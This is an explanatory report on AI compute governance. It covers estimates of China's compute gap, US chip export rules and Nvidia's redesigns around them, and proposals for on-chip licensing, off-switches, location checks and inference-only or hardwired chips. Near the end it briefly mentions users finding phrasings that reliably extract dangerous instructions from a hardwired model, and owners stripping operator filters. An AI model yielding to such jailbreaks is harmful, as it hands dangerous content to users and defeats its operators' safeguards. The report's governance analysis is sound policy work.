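In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings seemed to be in use, based partly on colour traces in the images that showed the cooling fans were turning. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that each chip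 took four months to go from sale to service.

Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent in computing power to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was estimated to have about 14 times as much computing power, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page has since raised that site's figure to 1.475 million H100 equivalents, about 18 times Horinger's central estimate. Even the top of Horinger's range is less than a tenth of the revised figure.

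The gap comes more from chips than from buildings or electricity. One Huawei 910C counts as 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, while one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5, so it takes more than three 910Cs to match a B200. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

National estimates show a large gap in AI computing power between the United States and China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the leading American cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The 5 percent figure covers what Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips, while the 10 percent figure covers what is in the country, based on customs and production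 records.

### Owners and users

Neither ownership nor location shows who uses a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, and Google uses much of its own hardware to serve cloud customers and run search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
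|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory may have had less computing power than OpenAI, which owned almost none. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, so the five developers used about 40 to 50 percent of the capacity in operation.

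Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, AI for science and robotics, or systems that choose advertisements and posts. Ownership data can't separate these uses, because the same GPU can train a language model one month and rank advertisements the next. It is easier to infer how a specialised chip is used. Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's Jalapeño are built for inference, so counting them would give some indication of how much computing goes into serving users.

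The ownership figures also leave out cross-border rentals. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in another country, Epoch AI attributes those GPUs to the cloud company that owns them. The H100-equivalent does not account for memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. Epoch AI's newer index, which includes memory and the links between chips, shows that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

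The sales data cover data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out the phones and laptops that run small models, and chips from makers such as Cerebras and Taalas. If cheap inference hardware spread AI to offices and homes, most of that spread would not appear in these figures.

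## Export rules and sales limits on chips

Governments can regulate AI by regulating hardware because AI work depends on large numbers of physical chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. They give four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Hardware is excludable because sellers can withhold chips from buyers. Regulators can measure and verify computing power. Finally, a few companies dominate the main steps of production, including chip design, manufacturing and extreme ultraviolet lithography.

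These properties depend largely on AI needing specialised chips. A rule can cover data-centre AI chips and ignore nearly everything else, but if leading models ran equally well on ordinary CPUs, a regulator would have to monitor office servers too. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and warn that controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power. Better algorithms and hardware reduce what a fixed limit can prevent, and some dangerous narrow models need little computing. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own.

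Specialisation makes AI chips easier to identify, but it can make their performance harder to measure. A single number can rank GPUs of similar design reasonably well. It is less reliable for comparing chips that get their speed from different sources, such as arithmetic, memory or a model built into the hardware.

### How the American rules measure a chip

The main American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the official definition, from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

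TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bit length)

Datasheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the product of the first two factors is the chip's advertised speed. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them, excluding speed-ups from sparsity.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 2,368.

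Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The rules use it to cover small chips that are as efficient as the best large ones.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Area, square millimetres | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 4.0 |

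The rules use the two measures together. The next table restates the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres. Other chips, such as gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

| TPP | The chip is outside the definition if its density is |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | any value |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | never outside |

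The H20 falls in the second row, with a TPP only 32 points below the upper limit. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under a density of 3.2. The H20 has that area because it uses the same large die as the H100, with many of the arithmetic units disabled.

### Rules and redesigns

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. It stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, including the AI models that support them.

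Nvidia's A100 had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply just by slowing the links between chips. The A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600 but kept the A100's arithmetic speed. Nvidia modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls, identifies two mistakes in the 2022 rule. The government put too much weight on link speed, which chipmakers could easily adjust, and underestimated how well many weaker chips could replace a few strong ones.

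A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition and added performance density as a criterion. Removing the condition brought the A800 and H800 under control. The rule also extended licensing to many more countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

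Nvidia again redesigned its products. It made the RTX 4090 D, a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, to get below the 4,800 performance limit, and the H20 for data centres. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory about a fifth faster. This makes it poor at training large models or processing long prompts, but it can be slightly faster than an H100 when generating answers for a single user.

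In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, if they deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. A Chinese company could therefore still buy this kind of memory attached to an H20, but not separately for use with its own processor.

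In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as well as any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

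The H20 shows why published limits lead companies to redesign their chips. A company must know the limit to obey it, and can then design the best chip that stays below it. A chip takes a year or more to develop, while the government can close each gap with a letter that takes effect at once, so chipmakers carry much of the risk.

### The rules in 2026

In December 2025 the administration announced a looser policy that would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The government now reviews export applications case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

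*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the H200 a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s. OpenAI's Jalapeño performs 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 53,600, far above the limit. The published rules include memory among the criteria for a complete chip for the first time. They also allow the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, nine months after the government restricted the H20.

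The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The exporter must list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.
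- Companies that rent out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

The testing condition also helps the government collect its fee. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the president imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of similar chips on 14 January, and that the government by default still refuses direct shipments from other countries to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

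The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that these sales improve China's ability to develop leading models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise get. It also describes the policy as ambiguous and hard to enforce. The bureau argues that the conditions protect American supply and that exports support American leadership in AI.

All these rules applied to shipments. Since 2009 the government had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips remotely in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to change this (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), though industry groups and some foreign governments opposed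 giving the government such broad powers.

The administration acted first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on 15 November that took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if their operator links them to share work. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

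The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already confirmed that exporters need a licence for chips meant for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The rule also repeals most of a worldwide framework that the bureau issued in January 2025 and stopped enforcing in May 2025. The framework had included a control on the weights of some closed models.

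The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other factors. Chinese companies' small share of the world's AI computing power is consistent with effective controls. But companies stockpiled chips before the limits took effect, and CSIS cites investigations that found smuggled orders worth more than $100 million. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese chipmakers. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor made in China using a 7-nanometre process, which the rules were meant to keep Chinese chipmakers from achieving.

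### What the measures miss

TPP works best for training, where chips spend much of their time on arithmetic. It is a poor guide to how fast a chip generates answers, as the H20 showed. The January 2026 rule accounts for memory, but only in deciding how the government reviews an application. The definition of a controlled chip, as amended in February 2025, does not include memory bandwidth. The government can still restrict a chip outside that definition by sending its maker a letter, but other makers then have to learn of the restriction from company filings.

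The bandwidth limit also has a gap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only traffic between the processor and DRAM, the kind of memory beside a GPU. Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep weights in SRAM on the processor itself, and that traffic does not count. Groq's first chip could read its SRAM at up to 80,000 gigabytes a second, twelve times the limit, but its bandwidth under the rule was zero. It performed 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 6,000. It would have needed a licence, but would have been well within both limits for case-by-case review.

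Performance density can even favour such designs, because SRAM adds to the area of the logic chip and so lowers its density. For example, an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,300, most of it filled with SRAM, has a density of 2.9, which puts it outside the definition. It can perform about 290 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Writing one token with an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 billion operations, so the chip's arithmetic capacity would be enough for about 18,000 tokens a second.

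SRAM's low capacity limits this in practice. A leading model can need a thousand such chips, and a system that large would be expensive and hard to hide.

Hardwired models raise a more basic difficulty. The definition counts multiplications of the form A × B + C, but in a hardwired chip B is a weight that never changes. Liu and colleagues' design encodes each weight in the position of a wire, so it needs far fewer multiplications than an ordinary circuit. A regulator could count either the multiplications the circuit physically performs or the larger number a programmable chip would need to get the same answer.

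Even the second method leaves room for disagreement. The table gives its results for Taalas's HC1, at 17,000 tokens a second for one user, and for one of the 16 chips in Liu and colleagues' design for GPT-OSS 120B. That model uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion weights for each token, but the design gives every weight its own circuits.

| Chip and assumption | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|
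| HC1, with 8-bit inputs | about 2,200 | Outside the definition |
| HC1, with 16-bit inputs | about 4,400 | Needs a licence |
| Liu and colleagues' chip, counting only weights in use, 8-bit inputs | about 1,300 | Outside the definition |
| The same chip, counting all its weights | about 30,000 | Needs a licence, and exceeds the limit for case-by-case review |

These figures are rough. The rule uses a chip's theoretical peak, which could be higher than the HC1's speed for one user. That peak normally comes from the maker's published claims, but Taalas advertises tokens per second rather than operations per second.

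The official text does not specify which method is right. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists ASICs and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, so a chip is not exempt just because nobody can reprogram it. But the text does not address multiplication by a constant. The 2022 version came closer to doing so, with a separate provision for circuits that do not run instructions and a note that counted each "modifiable weight" as an input. The bureau replaced these provisions in 2023 to simplify the calculation.

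Another rule may cover hardwired chips in the meantime. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip, unless it has fewer than 30 billion transistors or meets one of a few other tests. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors. An approved designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet that gives the chip's TPP, but someone would again have to decide how to count TPP for a hardwired chip.

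A gap in the export rules for hardwired chips might not matter much. Such a chip can't train a new base model, and its owner can't load a better one. If it contains a model that anyone can download, exporting it makes the model cheaper to use but doesn't provide a new capability. Exporting a chip with a leading closed model would be more serious, since the weights would go abroad with it. The control on weights might have covered such a chip, but that control is no longer in effect.

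### Training, inference or total capacity

Whether these gaps need closing depends on the purpose of the rules. One view is that the rules should concentrate on training, because the few large sites that train leading models are relatively easy to find, and preventing the training also prevents every later use of the model. Inference, by contrast, takes place in many small jobs, most of them harmless. On this view the H20 was a reasonable compromise, because it would take about 67,000 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of 10,000 H100s, and sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software. After the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a related warning to the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips.

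The opposing view is that inference has become too important to leave out of export rules. The number of chips available for inference determines how many AI agents a country can run for military and commercial work. Training reasoning models also involves generating huge numbers of tokens, so a chip that does this quickly helps to produce the next model. If that is right, the H20 was partly a training chip, regardless of its arithmetic speed.

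Reasoning models have weakened the case for a rule that covers only training, but different inference chips may still warrant different restrictions. A programmable inference chip can produce training data for any model its owner chooses, while a hardwired chip can only produce the outputs of the model built into it. A rule based on what a chip can be used for would therefore restrict hardwired chips less than their speed alone would suggest.

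A third approach is to limit total capacity regardless of its use, as the November 2026 rule does for rented computing. This suits programmable chips because an operator can switch a GPU from inference to training overnight, and an outsider may not notice. It also addresses the early mistake of judging chips one at a time. A customer could still divide its work among unconnected data centres, although this would make large training runs difficult.

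Total capacity also needs a unit, and a total measured in TPP has the same weaknesses as TPP itself. H100s totalling 12 million TPP can read about 2,500 terabytes a second from memory. H20s with the same total TPP could read about 20,000, eight times as much, and generate far more text. The new licence requirement applies only to chips within the published definition, so it does not cover the H20. Separate limits on arithmetic and on all memory traffic, including SRAM, would reflect capacity more accurately, but they would be more complicated, and companies already complained in 2022 that few people could understand the rules.

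### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A chipmaker can try to slow down one particular use of a chip instead of selling a slower chip. Nvidia did this in 2021 for commercial reasons unrelated to AI.

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying gaming cards in large numbers during a shortage. Ethereum's developers had made the mining calculation depend heavily on memory bandwidth so that ASICs would gain little advantage. This made gaming cards, with their fast memory, good mining machines. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several faster cards.

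Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, so that miners and gamers would each buy their own product. CMP cards had no display outputs, so miners could not resell them to gamers, which made them a riskier purchase than ordinary cards. CMP sales reached $266 million in one quarter of 2021 and fell to $24 million two quarters later. They totalled $550 million for the financial year, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

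Outsiders had defeated the limit by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later, and Nvidia then dropped the restriction. Gaming cards sold for well above their list prices throughout 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value. The limit may have sent some cards to gamers in its first months, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the shortage and the cryptocurrency market.

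The mining limit was easier to get around than the H20's because the gaming card's circuits could still mine at full speed. The card's owner also had it at home and had a financial reason to remove the restriction. An H20 is slow at arithmetic in every program, so its owner gains nothing by disguising the work. However, the mining limit left other uses alone, which no limit on TPP can do.

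## Designs for controls inside chips

Export rules take effect when a chip is sold or rented out, and Nvidia's mining limit lasted only until outsiders defeated it. Researchers have proposed controls inside AI chips that would keep working after the sale, for example by stopping a chip when its licence runs out. Such ideas are common in plans for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found kill switches in four. Three included licences delivered through firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it up and manages its basic functions.

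Designers of such controls face the same trade-off as designers of matrix units. A rule in fixed circuits takes up little space, needs its design checked only once, and is hard to rewrite after manufacture, but this also means that nobody can correct it. A chip built in late 2022 to enforce that year's export rule would still check link speed, a condition the American government dropped a year later. A rule in firmware can be updated to follow new law, but its reliability depends on the update process and the people who hold its keys.

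### Licences in firmware and in circuits

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the updatable version, which relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

1. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, which names one chip and a number of clock cycles.
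2. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence is new.
3. The firmware records the licence as used and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence covers 10^15 cycles, about six days at two billion cycles a second. The firmware doesn't have to recognise what the chip is calculating, so Petrie expects it to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limit. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, and Petrie estimated that chips already sold could receive an update within a year.

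In this design, the regulator uses one private key to produce licences, and the chip maker uses another to sign new firmware. Whoever holds the chip maker's key can change or remove the rule. The chip also has to refuse old firmware that lacks the rule or contains a known fault, so it stores a minimum version number that can only rise. An update can fix a fault only on chips whose owners install it.

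*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check into circuits and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a security block, controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right.

1. The block generates a random number so long that it will almost certainly never repeat.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to whoever authorises use, perhaps a national regulator or a group of countries.
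3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail.

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and in an unknown location, but with this design it only has to stop issuing licences.

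A block that checks a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, based on the area it takes up in smartcards and payment terminals. But blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5 percent of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

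Repeating the blocks provides most of the security, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, then do the same on each additional chip.

The fixed public key is harder to defend. If someone stole the matching private key, they could license every chip that relied on it, and no update could replace the public key. If the authority lost all its copies of the private key, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie suggests backups, signatures from several parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. The signing method is also permanent, and a future quantum computer might break it. The proposed answer is to build several kinds of block into each chip from the start, including some that use no cryptography.

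### A processor that oversees the chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more adaptable design called FlexHEG. The design puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, the guarantee processor.

1. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
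2. The guarantee processor records whatever the current rule requires, such as the number of operations spent on training a model.
3. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their records, so that the total covers a training run spread over many chips.
4. They sign a statement, for instance that the run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure, the code or the weights.
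5. If the participants have chosen enforcement, the guarantee processor can also block a run that breaks the rule.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can disable the AI chip permanently.

In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the rule that the processor enforces is written in software. The chip's owner, a government or a large majority of states could be able to change it, depending on whose signatures the processor accepts. The processor could also block the AI chip if new firmware doesn't arrive at regular intervals, such as every three months, so a change in the law could reach every working chip within one interval. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can examine it, but those states would also have to examine each new version of the firmware.

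Even this flexible design has fixed parts. The mechanism that responds to tampering is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules. Such a permission protects the chip's owner only if later updates can't withdraw it. Fixed hardware is useful here because it restrains the people who write the rules as well as the chips' owners.

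The guarantee processor can examine a calculation but not its purpose. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. Ansari adds that the design depends on a single processor, and that no published work shows how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

### Counters that chips already have

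The cheapest design reuses existing circuits. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and data sent to other chips. A licence could set a maximum for one of these counts, and added logic would stop or slow the chip when it reached the limit. Ansari describes a proposal in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1 percent of its normal speed.

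Chip makers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers this the weakest of the three designs against an owner who wants to cheat. The paper suggests using counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for checks between countries.

### How close the designs are

Neither of the first two designs has a public working prototype, and the third would still need new logic. Two other assessments cover some of the same topics. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each measure is now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates how feasible each one is and how long it would take to develop.

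| Measure | Ansari | Barnett and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Low | Not listed separately |
| Off-switches in circuits | Requires R&D | Low | Not listed separately |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Low | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Location checks by reply time | Near-term in software, R&D for hardened versions | Low | High, 2–4 years |
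| Chips for inference only | Not rated | Medium | Medium, 1–4 years |

The first three rows share one rating from Barnett and colleagues, who give a single rating to all controls on use that rely on special hardware. Location checks receive both the highest and the lowest ratings, although Scher contributed to both assessments. Much of the difference comes from the scales, since a measure can be quite feasible within four years and still have no secure prototype today.

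Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. The total is 5.5 to 8 years. Governments can impose such designs because so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last long enough.

If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made before the change would be only about 3 percent of the total after three years. But they would still exist, and a fixed number of old chips becomes more useful as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

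### Checking where a chip is

A location check asks less of a chip than metering does. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip replies after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is probably below 1,000 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. It may therefore cause false alarms for honest owners, but it can't make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place.

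Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for location checks and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip has to keep its private key secret, because another machine with a copy could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear whether current chips protect their keys well enough. A location check also can't reveal that someone is renting the chip from abroad, because remote rental doesn't change the chip's reply time.

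### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from reaching China illegally. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among options that include timed location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

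This leaves the department free to change methods, but it might also let exporters comply through audits alone, without any new function in the chip. The first mechanisms would be due within a year of the law's enactment, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be compulsory until late 2030. Rehman, a blogger without legal experience, objects to these deadlines and points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give smugglers time to move chips.

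The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises Foster's account.

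Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but his account fits the researchers' view that basic location checks are feasible. The association's doubts are more convincing for checks that must withstand deliberate tampering, because nobody has shown that such checks work on a large scale.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three bills and that Congress was on track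 to pass it within days.

### Privacy and the power to switch chips off

Metering and records of training runs reveal much more than a timed signal, which shows only roughly where a chip is. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that careless designs could help governments to spy on citizens and expose companies' trade secrets. Updatable controls carry a particular risk because a future government could add surveillance through the channel that delivers security fixes, which it could not do with a block that can only check licences.

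The block can still stop the chip, though, which may worry foreign buyers more. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because it would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, leverage over all the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of AI treaties often take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't switch off a reactor. Ansari says remote shutdown still needs technical R&D and rates it as politically "speculative".

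Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or using the guarantee processor only to verify claims, not to enforce rules. Shared approval would make abuse harder but also slow urgent corrections, since one state could delay a change the others wanted.

Chip makers would gain power as well. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a company such as Nvidia could use these mechanisms to enforce its terms of sale, for example by detecting gaming cards in AI data centres. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that some companies already use hardware licences commercially. A system that lawmakers introduce for security could therefore help sellers charge customers different prices for the same circuits.

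### Chips that run models but can't train them

A government could also allow wide sales of chips that run finished models but are too inefficient to train new ones. This kind of control needs no licence or key. Many companies already sell inference chips, but designed them to save money rather than to prevent training.

The two tasks have most of their arithmetic in common. To run one layer of a model, a chip multiplies the weights W by an input x. During training, it receives an error signal g and also calculates

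Wᵀg, which passes the error back to the previous layer, and

gxᵀ, which shows how to change the weights.

Training and inference both rely on matrix products when a chip processes many examples together. A chip with matrix units and rewritable memory therefore has most of what training requires, even if its maker provides no training software. Scher and Thiergart mention a writer who trained a model on Amazon's Inferentia, and conclude that owners could probably repurpose some inference chips without much effort. Other inference chips may already be too limited for training, for example because they perform operations in an inflexible order.

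A regulator would need evidence that training on such a chip stayed inefficient after skilled engineers had tried hard to improve it before relying on the chip. A lack of training software is poor evidence of this, especially now that AI systems can write kernels for unfamiliar chips.

The disadvantage also has to be larger for adversaries with more chips. If a chip is k times less efficient at training than an ordinary one, n of them can do the work of n/k ordinary chips. With k = 10, a company with 5,000 inference chips has the equivalent of 500 training chips, too few for a leading model, while a state with a million has the equivalent of 100,000. Scher and Thiergart assume that the adversary is a well-resourced state, which sets a much higher standard than stopping a company that has to make a profit.

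They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. A link of one megabyte a second would be enough for a group that generates 100,000 tokens a second, which sends out about 0.4 megabytes a second at four bytes a token. A training run with 70 billion 16-bit weights has to exchange 140 gigabytes of gradients at a time, and each exchange would take 39 hours over the same link. Ordinary network equipment, cameras and inspections could enforce the limit on existing chips.

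However, the margin is shrinking. Ansari cites research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold, which would reduce 39 hours to about 23 minutes. A strict limit would also block some permitted work, such as generating video.

Neither approach deals with a dangerous model that already exists, so Barnett and colleagues treat limits on training and limits on inference as separate tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used also can't reach secret data centres.

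### A model that nobody can change

A chip with one model built in is the extreme case of an inference-only chip, because even a million of them would give their owner no capacity to train a new base model. The fixed weights also make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart say that one difficulty in checking another country's AI models is making sure the model tested is the one in use. If the weights are part of the circuit, every chip made from the same masks has the same weights.

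The same property makes flaws permanent. If users find, six months after a chip goes on sale, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets dangerous instructions from the model, the maker may produce a corrected chip, but the old ones will keep working wherever their buyers have put them. Ansari notes that developers can't recall or patch open weights after releasing them. With a hardwired chip, even an owner who wants to fix the weights can't.

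The software around the model can still change. An operator can filter requests and answers, add instructions to each prompt, or limit the tools the model may use. These measures work well when the maker runs the chips in its own data centre, but a customer who owns the chip can remove them.

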